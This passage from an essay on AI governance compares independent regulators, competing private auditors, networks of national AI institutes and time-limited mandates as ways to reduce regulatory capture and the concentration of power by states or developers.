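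The three regulators would probably be less independent than this, because the same few companies would lobby all of them and hire their staff. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several independent overseers, along with licensed private auditors and insurers that compete to check whether AI agents meet public safety goals. Competition could improve their methods, but if developers chose the auditors, they would have influence over them that they might otherwise have had to gain over a public regulator.

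Networks of national institutes go further in avoiding a single centre. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI changes too quickly for one global body to govern it. It proposes expanding the existing mix of national institutes, standards organisations and international forums instead. If one of these failed, others could continue its work, and countries could learn from each other's experiments. Someone who captured one institute would also risk another testing the same model and publishing a different result.

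Kerry and colleagues model their network approach mainly on the internet because it works without a central governing body. But internet names still depend on ICANN's single root key, so a network can also contain a point that somebody might capture. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their approach, including that any broad agreement on military AI would need the United States and China to agree first, and that forums with many different members tend to find less common ground.

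A network of institutes would reduce the danger of a captured global authority largely because nobody would hold global authority, and strong states would keep much of the power. When Washington blocked Britain's institute from seeing American models early, the other institutes had no way to overrule the decision. A network could still help expose capture and make it easier to reverse, because it would preserve expertise outside any central body that governments later created. It would be a poor substitute for a central body if somebody had to stop a dangerous training run in a country that refused to stop it.

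Temporary mandates shorten the time in which capture can happen. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of capture is under 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues for a time limit, but on the grounds that people will be better at designing permanent institutions after they have thought longer and have advanced AI to help them. Scher and colleagues set no end date for their proposed halt, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

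An expiry date also helps whoever is strongest when it arrives. If an inspection body closed before the danger had passed, the companies and states with the most chips could resume the race with a lead. If a single approved developer had far better AI than anyone else when its mandate expired, its leaders could refuse to give up control. A time limit would be much easier to enforce if the members had kept chips, skilled staff and capable models of their own, because they could carry on without the project and resist it if necessary.
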